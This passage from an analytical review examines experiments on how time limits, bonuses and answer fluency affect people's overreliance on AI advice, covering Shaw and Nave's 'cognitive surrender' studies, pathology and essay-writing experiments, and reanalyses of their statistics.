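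In one version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. But if one person in ten were prone to accept such errors, a group of 15 would still include no such person about a fifth of the time.

The highlighting makes the check easier, but a blue line running through a wall also shows that the answer is wrong, and someone who had no thought of checking might still notice it. The highlighting results therefore fit the cost–benefit account without ruling out the alternative. The bonus is a cleaner test because it gives no hint about which suggestions are wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues also point out that their mazes were low-stakes, that some participants enjoyed them, and that their explanations were perfect. A chatbot that wrongly dates the repeal of the Corn Laws to 1848 won't highlight the error.

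Holstein and colleagues asked 180 participants to identify distorted images with AI advice, and offered some of them bonuses for working out the answers themselves. One group earned 6p for each right answer. Another earned 3p, plus 3p more if they had chosen to work the answer out themselves. The last group could earn an extra 6p for independent work, but only on images where the AI had low confidence. This targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved results, while the flat bonus led people to pursue the extra money and become less accurate. People clearly respond to payment, but the targeted bonus may also have drawn their attention to the images on which they should doubt the AI.

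Having something at stake may not fully restore people's caution. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people film questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. Small payments for accuracy made people consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI.

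### Answers that raise no doubt

People have to think of checking an answer before they can decide whether a check is worthwhile. Usually something prompts the thought, such as an odd claim or a missing reference. A fluent, confident answer may give no such prompt, and then they never make that decision.

One explanation for skipped checks builds on dual-process theory, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized. The theory distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, most people first think the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. In several versions of the theory, people use System 2 only when they sense a conflict or feel unsure, so someone who feels sure of 10 cents doesn't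 check it.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) accept that the two-system picture is simplistic, and they cite critics such as Kruglanski and Gigerenzer, who argue that intuitive and deliberate judgments follow common principles. They themselves object that the theory assumes all thinking happens inside the head. They add a System 3, which is reasoning that an AI does outside the brain and a person can call on at will.

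Shaw and Nave distinguish two ways of using System 3. In cognitive offloading, a person hands over part of the work but keeps thinking about the problem. In cognitive surrender, the person adopts the AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. A student who asks for a list of dates and fits them into what she already knows about a famine is offloading, while one who pastes in an AI-written paragraph unread is surrendering. Shaw and Nave propose that people treat fluent, confident output as authoritative, which weakens the conflict or doubt that would normally bring in System 2. Such conflict or doubt is even less likely to arise when time is short. An awkward or surprising answer can make people think harder.

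They don't regard surrender as always irrational, since deferring to a system that is usually right can be the best policy. The rule *p* × *d* × *L* > *c* gives the same result, as the last row of the table illustrates. The two accounts differ on how people arrive at that policy and whether they would abandon it when the numbers change.

The worry that reliable machines make people less attentive is much older than chatbots. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Bainbridge's "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over routine work, the people who did it become supervisors and lose the practice they need to step in when the machine fails. Later researchers found that reliable automation can make people complacent, so they monitor it less and understand less of what it is doing.

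Complacent people may still be weighing whether a check is worth the effort. In Manzey and colleagues' spacecraft simulation, participants opened fewer optional readings after a run of correct diagnoses, but such a run is good evidence that *p* is low, so this could be a sensible way to save effort. The 11 who followed the false diagnosis after opening all the evidence against it are harder to explain, because they had already made the effort to check. The cost–benefit rule can only describe their failure as a low *d*. Since people without an aid rarely made the same mistake, having the aid's answer in mind probably kept the 11 from noticing the conflict.

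Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users and found some evidence for both accounts. One participant knowingly accepted lower quality when rushing, because the work had to get done. Another said that when really busy they "might not even realize" they were using AI mindlessly. A third became more careful after finding that an article the AI had cited didn't exist.

They then gave 36 people Python programming tasks with an AI coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it visibly failed the automated checks, and sometimes it had a defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants easily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect. A visible failure raises *p* as well as doubt, so the difference between the two kinds of error fits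 both accounts. The participants' confidence better distinguishes the accounts, because people who had knowingly taken a risk to save time should have been less sure of the result, unless they thought the risk was tiny.

### Objections to System 3

In *Before You Think*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) argue that cognitive surrender is just deference, which philosophers have long studied. A patient defers in this way when accepting a doctor's diagnosis without understanding the reasoning. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues expect that a confident human adviser giving the same answers would produce much the same results as Shaw and Nave's chatbot, but they don't test this. They also cite research in which AI amplified people's biases more than other people did. They take this as a sign of something beyond ordinary deference, which fits poorly with their expectation about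 a human adviser.

They also call "System 3" a misnomer, because a person can surrender only to something outside their own mind, which would mean the AI isn't another system of the mind. They add that the theory assumes people choose to consult a chatbot, but AI increasingly selects and summarizes information before anyone asks, as in the summaries at the top of search results. They have a rival theory to defend, System 0, which is built around this kind of background filtering. Even if they are right that surrender is deference, it is still unclear whether people weigh anything before they defer. Someone might defer to a doctor after considering how often doctors are right, or without considering anything.

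Jim Shimabukuro, in a commentary written with help from Claude, objects that Shaw and Nave never show how their theory's predictions differ from those of automation bias, the older idea that people follow automated recommendations instead of looking for information themselves. He also finds the mechanism vague, because fluency might work as a sign of truth, authority, or both, and notes that they tested the theory on trick questions like the bat-and-ball problem. The choice of questions matters because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones intuition suggests, which gave participants unusually little reason to doubt them. Most students have no such intuition about a factual question like when Parliament repealed the Corn Laws.

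The scoring is a more serious problem for finding out whether people consider if a check is worth the effort. When people consulted the AI and its answer was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted following that answer as surrender, and rejecting it and answering correctly as offloading. They didn't record whether people checked the answer, so someone who followed it after deciding that the puzzle wasn't worth the effort counts as having surrendered. Someone who solved the puzzle before opening the chat, and then ignored the AI, counts as having offloaded.

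Studies of learning have a similar problem. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses the distinction to explain why generative AI reduced what students retained from maths problems but calculators and spreadsheets did not. A calculator does the arithmetic but leaves the student to plan the solution, whereas a chatbot can do both. This explanation is plausible, but a student who calmly decided that the homework wasn't worth doing would learn just as little.

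### What would tell the accounts apart

Both accounts predict that people will check less under a deadline, so observing this can't show which account is right. A better test is to raise the stakes, or make checking almost effortless, without hinting at which answers are wrong. If people weigh every check, checking should return fully once it is clearly worth the time and effort. If fluent answers keep people from even thinking of checking, neither change should help. Shaw and Nave hold a milder view, in which rewards and feedback can re-engage System 2, so they expect a partial return.

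Higher pay reduced overreliance in the mazes, but in Shaw and Nave's experiment people who received both rewards and feedback still followed more than half of the wrong answers. We would expect a partial effect like this if people weigh some checks and never think of others, but it could also occur if they weigh every check. Suppose a bonus doubles *L* from 30 to 60 minutes. A student who thinks one answer in ten is wrong will start checking, because the benefit of a three-minute check rises from 2.4 minutes to 4.8. Her friend, who thinks one in 50 is wrong, will still skip the check, because for her the benefit doesn't exceed three minutes until *L* passes 187.5 minutes. If half the class thinks like the student and half like her friend, the bonus gets only half of them to check, even though all of them are weighing the decision.

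Researchers could separate these cases by asking people beforehand how often they expect the AI to be wrong, then raising the stakes until even the most trusting should check. They would need to count checks as well as the errors people accept. They could also add a plain reminder that checking is possible. A reminder doesn't change the time and effort a check takes or the loss from an error, so it shouldn't affect people who have already weighed the decision, unless they take it as a hint that the answers are bad. If people check more after the reminder, some of them probably hadn't thought of checking.

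## Time limits when the AI gives a single answer

Even in the simplest experiments, with one question, one AI answer and a clock, time limits have raised reliance on the AI in some cases and left it flat or lowered it in others. Many researchers start from the assumption that people with less time will follow the AI more, since following its answer is usually quicker than working one out. For instance, *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025) gave participants either 15 or 4 seconds to respond to each scenario and hypothesized that the shorter limit would increase overreliance.

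### Trick questions and an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave used a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. One of the original questions is the bat-and-ball problem. Another asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines need 5 minutes to make 5 widgets. Each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes, so 100 machines make 100 widgets in 5 minutes, but the tempting answer is 100 minutes. Many people have already seen the original questions, so Shaw and Nave used seven reworded ones. Participants typed their answers.

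The survey page for each question included a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants could ask it anything or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, each with a short explanation. On a question like the one about widgets, it would give either 5 minutes or 100 minutes as the answer, with the same confidence.

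Study 1 had no time limit. Its 359 participants worked in a university lab, 121 without the chatbot and 238 with access to it. Those with access opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they gave the chatbot's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. Both figures include questions on which they never opened the chat.

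The 79.8% probably overstates how often the chatbot changed people's answers. People with access consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the questions it was set to get wrong, and gave its wrong answer on about 42% of all such questions. Yet their accuracy was only 14 percentage points lower than that of people without a chatbot, who got 54% of the questions wrong. Many of those who followed the chatbot would presumably have made the same mistake anyway. Someone who thinks of 100 minutes, opens the chat and reads "100 minutes" counts as having followed the chatbot, although it didn't change their answer. Shaw and Nave didn't ask people for an answer before they consulted the chatbot, so they can't separate these people from those who gave up a right answer because of it.

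Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence didn't fall significantly when they received more wrong answers. A student who feels this sure has little reason to open her textbook, whether or not she is short of time.

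### Thirty seconds per question

In Study 2, Shaw and Nave gave 228 people a 30-second countdown for each question and let 257 others take as long as they liked. About 70% of the 485 participants took part online and the rest in the lab. Everyone could use the chatbot on six of the seven questions and worked alone on the other, which came at a random point. Thirty seconds is tight, because a participant who used the chatbot had to read the question, type a message, wait for the reply, read it and type an answer.

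The time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% without the chatbot, and from 51.9% to 38.9% when the chatbot was available. Hurried people consulted the chatbot no more often than unhurried people did (on 49.9% of questions, against 53.9%). When they did consult it, they were also no more likely to follow its wrong answers (72.3%, against 74.6%).

The two groups differed more in how often they followed right answers. Unhurried people followed 80.3% of these and hurried people 67.4%, so hurried people followed the chatbot slightly more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This reversal may be due to chance, because a test of whether the time limit had a different effect for right and wrong answers was not significant (odds ratio 0.61, 95% interval 0.34 to 1.10).

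It could also come from the choice of questions. Suppose a participant opens the chat on the widget question, notices that she has five seconds left and types the first number she thinks of, 100, without using what the chatbot told her. She is counted as overriding a right answer if the chatbot said 5, and as following a wrong one if it said 100. Hurried guesses like this would lower the follow rate for right answers and raise it for wrong ones. With factual questions, such as the date of the repeal of the Corn Laws, a student's guess would seldom match the chatbot's error, so hurried guesses would lower the follow rate for wrong answers too.

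Shaw and Nave also conclude that a correct chatbot can protect people from the effects of time pressure. They divided participants into 170 "Independents", who used the chatbot at most once, and 315 "AI-Users", who used it more than once. Independents' accuracy was 17.5 percentage points lower with the time limit than without it (34.0% against 51.5%). For AI-Users on questions where the chatbot was right, accuracy was 8.7 points lower (71.3% against 80.0%).

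This comparison is weaker than the rest of the experiment because participants sorted themselves into the two groups, and the time limit may have influenced which group they joined. When Shaw and Nave pooled their studies and included all participants, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both without the chatbot and when the chatbot was right. By that measure, a correct chatbot did not reduce the effect of time pressure, though it raised accuracy a great deal with or without that pressure. Hurried AI-Users got 71.3% of questions right when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong, so the quality of the answer affected their accuracy far more than the time limit did.

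### The pooled analysis

The pooled analysis covers 9,593 answers from 1,372 people, including a third study on rewards and feedback. One of its results seems to contradict Study 2. Shaw and Nave looked at the cases in which someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. They counted following the wrong answer as surrender, rejecting it and getting the question right as a successful override, and rejecting it but giving another wrong answer as a failed override.

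| After consulting a chatbot that was wrong | No time limit | 30-second limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the wrong answer | about 76% | 80.0% |
| Successful override | about 18% | 6.2% |
| Failed override | about 6% | 13.8% |

(The figures for people without a time limit follow from the rounded changes in the paper, and the 80.0% is what remains after subtracting the two kinds of override.)

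In their statistical model, time pressure roughly tripled the odds of surrender rather than a successful override (odds ratio 3.19, 95% interval 1.03 to 9.88). The shares in the table give nearly the same result. There were about four surrenders for every successful override without a time limit (76 / 18) and about 13 with one (80 / 6.2).

The odds of surrender rose under the time limit mainly because successful overrides became rare, so the odds ratio does not mean that deadlines make people three times as likely to surrender. Even if the share of people following the wrong answer had stayed at 76%, there would have been about 12 surrenders for every successful override under the limit. The odds ratio leaves out failed overrides, which more than doubled.

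The results are therefore compatible. Hurried people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers nearly as often as unhurried people did (about 20% of the time, compared with 24%), but when they did, fewer than a third of their own answers were right, compared with about three-quarters for unhurried people. Similarly, a hurried student might sense that 1848 is the wrong year for the repeal of the Corn Laws but, with no time to look it up, write 1847 instead of the correct year, 1846.

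The estimate is also imprecise, with an interval that runs from almost no effect to nearly a tenfold increase. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong and hurried people consulted it about half the time, so Study 2 should have produced around 340 hurried consultations with a wrong answer. At an override rate of 6.2%, people successfully overrode the chatbot in only about 21 of these. The pooled analysis also takes its unhurried answers from several studies, so it doesn't only compare people whom Shaw and Nave randomly assigned to have a time limit or not.

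### What timeouts may do to the rates

Some of the hurried participants presumably ran out of time. Shaw and Nave followed earlier research in scoring timeouts as incorrect, which can distort both the error rate and the follow rate. A blank can't match the chatbot's answer, so if blanks are counted, they lower the follow rate and can be mistaken for failed overrides.

Even a few blank answers would affect this comparison. Among hurried people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong, 72.3% gave its answer. If 3% of these consultations had ended in a blank, the follow rate among people who answered would equal the unhurried group's 74.6%. If 10% had, it would be about 80%, modestly higher than in the unhurried group. Blanks are a less plausible explanation for the fall in the follow rate for right answers, since they would have to make up about 16% of those consultations to account for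 all of it.

Blanks might also explain a discrepancy in the paper. Only Study 2 had a time limit, so its 72.3% and the pooled 80.0% should describe the same answers. Dropping about a tenth of the consultations from the pooled count would turn 72.3% into 80.0%. The main text doesn't explain the difference or give the number of timeouts. If the pooled shares exclude blanks, the extra failed overrides are real wrong answers, but if they include blanks, some of those overrides may come from people who ran out of time.

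### Do deadlines make people defer more?

A common summary of this research is that deadlines make people defer more to AI. Shaw and Nave expected time pressure to increase reliance on the chatbot, and in their discussion they argue that deferring appeals to hurried people, who are less likely to feel doubt.

Study 2 doesn't show more deference under a time limit, though the argument is plausible. Multiplying the consultation rate by the follow rate gives an estimate of how often people consulted the chatbot and adopted its error, out of all the questions on which it was set to be wrong. This was about 40% without a limit (53.9% × 74.6%) and 36% with one (49.9% × 72.3%). Even with the pooled follow rate of 80.0%, the estimate for the group with a limit is 40%, no higher than for the group without one.

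The study doesn't prove that deadlines have no effect on deference either. Unanswered questions could hide a small rise in deference, and a 30-second limit leaves little time to consult a chatbot at all. People with two minutes might have time to ask but not to think, and they could well defer more. Study 2 does support the narrower claim that hurried people who had consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer were less likely to end up with the right one. For a student, this may be as harmful as deferring more. But telling her to distrust the chatbot more would be a poor remedy, because the hurried participants rejected wrong answers at nearly the normal rate and then failed to find the right ones.

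### Advice that is already on the screen

Consulting an AI takes no time if its advice appears with the question. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues tested this kind of advice in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024). These earlier experiments used a purpose-built adviser instead of a chatbot.

Participants played doctors treating sick aliens. For each alien, they had to work out the best of several medicines from a list of symptoms and a set of logical rules specific to that alien. A second-best medicine treated fewer symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, and gave a short reason. Some participants saw this advice along with the puzzle. Others had to answer first and could revise their answer after seeing the advice.

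Each puzzle had a soft time limit of 60 seconds, after which the clock went into negative numbers, as in Haduong and Smith's hotel-review study. People who saw the advice after answering had another 20 seconds to reconsider. Nobody had to leave an answer blank, so timeouts can't distort the results. Swaroop and colleagues counted overreliance as giving the same answer as the AI when it recommended either a wrong or a second-best medicine. This is broader than accepting a wrong answer, since the second-best medicine still treats the alien correctly.

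In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, alternating between blocks with and without the clock. When the advice came with the puzzle, overreliance was 51% without the clock and 56% with it, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.13). But people who had worked against the clock kept up their speed after it disappeared, so the untimed blocks weren't a reliable measure of unhurried work.

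The second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of its 316 participants a single 20-minute block, either with or without the clock. Overreliance on advice shown with the puzzle was 41% for unhurried people and 59% for hurried ones (*p* = 0.008). The standard errors imply a true difference of roughly 7 to 29 percentage points. The hurried rates were similar in the two experiments (56% and 59%), so most of the disagreement comes from the unhurried rates, which fits the idea that the clock's influence carried over in the first experiment. The second experiment is the closest thing to a replication here, though not an exact one, because its design differed.

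The time limit had a less certain effect on people who answered before seeing the advice. Their overreliance was 36% without the limit and 44% with it, which Swaroop and colleagues describe as a marginal increase. Another group got advice before answering on some puzzles, after answering on others and not at all on the rest. Their overreliance was lower with the time limit (44%) than without it (50%). Without the limit, this group already relied heavily on advice that came with the puzzle, perhaps because they got it only some of the time, and the limit didn't increase that reliance further.

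Despite the extra overreliance, the time limit was a fairly good trade-off for people who saw the advice with the puzzle. Those with the limit took 41 seconds per puzzle instead of 76, and their average score was 74% instead of 77%. People without any AI scored 51% with the limit and 66% without it. The trade-off would be worse in an emergency room, where the harm from one wrong medicine can outweigh the benefit of the minutes saved.

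### Less time to reconsider

The timing of the pressure may matter as much as its strength. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) gave people spatial reasoning tasks and asked them to estimate how many things they could see. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The researchers varied the time allowed for the first and final answers separately.

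Participants were less likely to follow the AI when they had less time to make the final decision, although time pressure is usually expected to increase reliance. The effect of limiting the time for the first answer depended on the task. People tended to stick to their first answers.

Time pressure may push people towards whichever answer is quickest to give, which would explain this result and several of the others. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, participants already had an answer, so keeping it was quickest. When Swaroop and colleagues showed the AI's recommendation with the puzzle, accepting it was quicker than working through the rules. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, consulting the chatbot took time, and the quickest answer was often the first one that came to mind.

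This is only an interpretation, and one result doesn't fit it. Participants in Swaroop and colleagues' study who had already answered the puzzles themselves should have followed the AI less under time pressure, but if anything they followed it more. A direct test would keep the questions and time limit the same and vary only whether the AI's answer is already on the screen, has to be requested, or arrives after the person has answered.

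The explanation suggests that the risk for students depends on whether they have already written something. With ten minutes left, a student who has notes on the Corn Laws may ignore a chatbot's correct suggestion because revising her notes takes time. If her page is blank and the chatbot's paragraph is already open, pasting it is her quickest option.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

Specialists doing a familiar task might be less easily swayed. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, estimated tumour-cell percentages alone and later with an AI. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the 20 images. The researchers chose ten seconds because the fastest person in a pilot test took about that long per image. The image blurred after three-quarters of the time, but participants could still enter an estimate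 after the countdown. The AI was a real model and did well on about half of the images and badly on many of the others.

The experts moved their estimates further towards the AI's when they were hurried. Their average alignment with the AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. The increase was fairly consistent across the experts, with an average of about half the standard deviation of their individual changes, but it was small in practical terms. If an expert first estimates 30% and the AI's estimate is 50%, an alignment of 0.49 gives a final estimate of 39.8%, and 0.55 gives 41%.

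The alignment score is a variant of the weight of advice that measures the size of each change but not its direction. If an expert says 30%, sees the AI's 50% and then says 20%, the score is 0.25, although the expert moved away from the advice. Random variation between the two rounds therefore raises the score even for someone who ignores the AI. Hurried estimates may well vary more, so part of the rise from 0.49 to 0.55 could be noise.

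Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, reanalysed the same experiment and largely addressed this problem. They modelled each final estimate as a mixture of the expert's first estimate and the AI's, which takes direction into account. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, while the weight of the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This supports the view that hurried experts leaned more on the AI, although it compares two separate models rather than testing the difference directly. The paper's average alignment scores are slightly lower, at 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, and the difference is still significant (*p* = 0.017). More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Each step up in experience band, such as from 5–10 years to 10–15, lowered alignment by 0.06, about as much as the countdown raised it.

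Relying more on the AI was probably sensible. Without it, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points when unhurried and 15.3 when hurried. With it, the average errors were 11.7 and 12.2 points. Someone whose judgment has become less reliable should give more weight to a second opinion if it is usually good.

A companion paper, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), counts the cases in which the AI did clear harm. It uses a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. A case counted as harm if an expert's own estimate was on the correct side of the cut-off and the expert then moved to the wrong side, in agreement with a mistaken AI. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it. The AI also helped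 experts correct 29 judgments that had been on the wrong side.

The 7% is a share of all the estimates that experts made with the AI, including those where bad advice could not have overturned a correct judgment because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. It is therefore not comparable with the 72% or 80% in Shaw and Nave's experiments. The rate at which experts followed wrong answers would be higher than 7%.

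Rosbach and colleagues suggest that time pressure made this kind of error more severe but not more frequent. The final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points in the 19 cases with time pressure and 19.4 in the 19 cases without it. But the errors varied so much within each group that this difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers present it as a descriptive result and did not test its significance. They also acknowledge that they may have had too few cases to detect a change in frequency.

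The countdown also weakened false confirmation, the influence of an AI estimate that matches the expert's earlier mistake. Rosbach and colleagues think hurried experts may rely on the AI whether or not its estimate matches theirs.

All three papers describe the same 28 people and 20 images, so their agreement isn't replication. Other researchers' results are mixed. The companion paper cites a 2008 experiment by Rice and colleagues in which people relied more on automation under time pressure, and a later one by Rieger and Manzey in which they relied on it less.

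### Outcomes compared

None of these experiments directly recorded whether people checked the AI's answer, so the table below has no verification rate. The figures can't be compared across experiments because the tasks, time limits and definitions differ. "No clear change" means the difference is small or could easily be due to chance.

| Experiment | Outcome | Unhurried | Hurried | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
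| Shaw and Nave, Study 2 | Consultation rate | 53.9% | 49.9% | No clear change |
| | Follow rate, wrong answers | 74.6% | 72.3% | No clear change |
| | Follow rate, right answers | 80.3% | 67.4% | Fell |
| | Accuracy with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% | Fell |
| | Accuracy without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% | Fell |
| Shaw and Nave, pooled | Successful overrides | about 18% | 6.2% | Fell |
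| | Failed overrides | about 6% | 13.8% | Rose |
| Swaroop and colleagues, first experiment | Overreliance, advice shown with the puzzle | 51% | 56% | No clear change |
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | Overreliance, advice shown with the puzzle | 41% | 59% | Rose |
| | Overreliance, advice shown after a first answer | 36% | 44% | Marginal rise |
| Cao and colleagues | Following the AI, by time for the final decision | Higher | Lower | Fell |
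| Rosbach and colleagues | Alignment with the AI | 0.49 | 0.55 | Rose |
| Rosbach and colleagues, companion paper | Correct judgments overturned | 7% | 7% | No change |

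## Time limits when people write from documents with a chatbot

In the single-answer experiments, people could only accept or reject the AI's answer. People writing with a chatbot have more options. A student with a folder of sources on the Corn Laws can ask the chatbot to summarize one of them, borrow an argument from the reply, paste in a sentence and ignore the rest. A deadline could change any of these steps, and a follow rate would not measure most of these changes.

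In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay from seven documents. Some could use a chatbot early in the task, some throughout, some only near the end and some never.

### The task and the time limits

Participants played members of a city council. A company, Hallman, had contaminated the city's water and was offering to address the damage if the city dropped its lawsuits and freed the company from future liability. Participants had to decide whether to accept the offer, and explain why, using only the documents provided. These included a government brochure on the chemical's toxicity, a leaked company estimate of the clean-up costs, a campaign group's pamphlet and an interview with Hallman's founder on his 90th birthday. Some of the documents were irrelevant and untrustworthy.

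The documents, the chatbot and a box for the essay were on one screen. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, had all seven documents loaded and linked its replies to them. Zhi and Lee (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Impact on Cognition* that it couldn't insert text into the essay. Anyone who wanted its wording had to paste or retype it.

The researchers chose the limits through pilot studies. In the first, 60 people worked without a limit and took 20 minutes on average. About a third of chatbot users' cursor activity was in the chatbot, so the researchers defined "early" and "late" access as the first and last third of the time. Three more pilots, with 280 people in all, confirmed that 10 minutes felt rushed and 30 felt ample. In the 10-minute version, people with early access had the chatbot for 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

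### How the researchers scored the work

An essay earned a point for each valid argument on a fixed list, each explicit reference to a document and each explicit judgment of a source's trustworthiness. It lost a point for each fabrication, writing error or repeated argument. For example, a participant who made four of the listed arguments, named two documents, called the pamphlet one-sided and made one spelling mistake would score 4 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 6.

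A language model graded the essays. One of the researchers also scored the work of 100 participants by hand and agreed with the model on 94.7% of the decisions about whether an essay contained a given argument.

After the essay, participants summarized the documents from memory, with pasting disabled. They got one point for each correct summary and half a point for each partly correct one, up to a maximum of 7. They also rated each document's relevance, trustworthiness and stance, and judged whether eight factual statements were right.

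### The reversal in essay scores

| Chatbot access | Essay, 10 min | Essay, 30 min | Recall, 10 min | Recall, 30 min | Trustworthiness judged correctly, 10 min | Same, 30 min |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 | 28.5% | 37.7% |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 | 28.3% | 34.0% |
| Late | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 | 35.6% | 39.0% |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 | 35.3% | 44.3% |

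People who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays when they had 10 minutes and the worst when they had 30. The effect of access clearly depended on the time available (*p* < 0.001 for the interaction), but most of the individual comparisons are much less certain. With 10 minutes, early and continuous access both led to significantly better essays than late access, but not significantly better than no AI. With 30 minutes, essay scores did not differ significantly between any of the access groups.

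The two comparisons most likely to be quoted, 3.80 against 2.75 and 4.51 against 5.76, are only trends. Going by the standard errors, the first gap is 1.05 points, give or take about 1.2, and the second is 1.25 points, give or take about 1.1. The second would be just statistically significant on its own, but not after the researchers correct for comparing every pair of groups. Because the gaps run in opposite directions, they differ by 2.3 points, give or take about 1.7, and that difference is easier to distinguish from chance than either gap alone. The paper's abstract is more definite, stating that access from the start improved performance under pressure and impaired it with sufficient time.

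The firmer result is that the extra 20 minutes raised scores less for people with early or continuous access to the chatbot than for people with late access or none. The extra time added 3.01 points for people without AI and 3.91 for people with late access (both *p* < 0.001), compared with 1.22 for people with continuous access (*p* < 0.05) and 0.71 for people with early access. Another comparison supports this. People with continuous access in the short version and people with early access in the long version all had the chatbot for 10 minutes, but the second group then had 20 more minutes to work alone. They scored about one point higher, a third of what the same 20 minutes added for people who never had the chatbot.

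Zhi and colleagues think early replies anchored people to the documents and arguments the chatbot had raised first. People may also have stopped working hard once they had a decent draft, which would produce the same scores. Participants earned a flat $4 for the short version and $8 for the long one and could not leave the task early, so someone with a passable essay after 12 minutes had little reason to improve it.

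In the long version, people with early access to AI scored 1.25 points lower than people with no AI. They made fewer valid arguments (4.56 against 5.12), which accounts for less than half of the gap. The rest must come from the other parts of the score, so people with early access must have referred to documents less, judged sources less or lost more points for errors.

### Memory and judgment of the sources

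A student who remembers her sources can notice when a chatbot gets them wrong, though recall isn't itself a check. With 10 minutes, people remembered about two of the seven documents, with or without AI. With 30 minutes, people without AI remembered three, while people with continuous access still remembered two, a statistically significant difference. People with early access also remembered fewer than people without AI, but that difference was only a trend (*p* < 0.1).

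People with continuous access also judged trustworthiness less accurately in the long version (34.0% correct, against 44.3% without AI). This difference is significant, but Zhi and colleagues advise caution because the effect is modest. In the short version, people with access from the start also scored about seven percentage points lower than people without AI, but this difference could be due to chance.

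All of these scores are low. Picking at random from "trustworthy", "mixed" and "untrustworthy" would get about a third right, although participants could also answer "I don't know" or "I didn't read this", which counted as wrong. A careful reader might also disagree with the answer key, which marks the chemical workers' union, a supporter of Hallman's offer, as trustworthy and the newspaper report as untrustworthy. Such disagreement would lower everyone's scores but would not explain why the groups differ.

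Participants gave little sign of noticing any of this. Their ratings of their own critical thinking hardly varied with chatbot access.

### Pasting under pressure

The interface logged each paste. The researchers confirmed that the text came from the chatbot and counted how many of its words were in the essay.

| Chatbot access | Pasted, 10 min | Share of their essays | Pasted, 30 min | Share of their essays |
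| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 3 of 39 (8%) | 20.6% | 7 of 51 (14%) | 10.0% |
| Throughout | 3 of 50 (6%) | 57.5% | 6 of 52 (12%) | 19.8% |
| Late | 2 of 50 (4%) | 49.3% | 7 of 48 (15%) | 16.1% |

Few people pasted chatbot text, and the share was lower under time pressure. Across the three kinds of access, 8 of 139 hurried people did so (6%), compared with 20 of 151 unhurried people (13%). The researchers didn't test this difference, but a simple calculation suggests it is borderline statistically significant. Hurried people may have been less willing to paste, or they may have had less text to paste because they had less time to ask the chatbot for it.

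The gap looks much larger when measured as a share of the essay, but it rests on only nine people. Among those with continuous access who pasted chatbot text, that text filled an average of 57.5% of the essay for the three under time pressure and 19.8% for the six who weren't. If one more hurried person had pasted a sentence that made up a tenth of their essay, the 57.5% would have dropped to about 46%.

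The essays were also shorter under pressure, at very roughly 200 words instead of 300, so a pasted paragraph of the same length made up a larger share of the essay. People with continuous access pasted an average of about seven words each under either time limit, counting those who pasted nothing. These logs support at most a hunch that a deadline makes a few people paste a great deal while most paste nothing.

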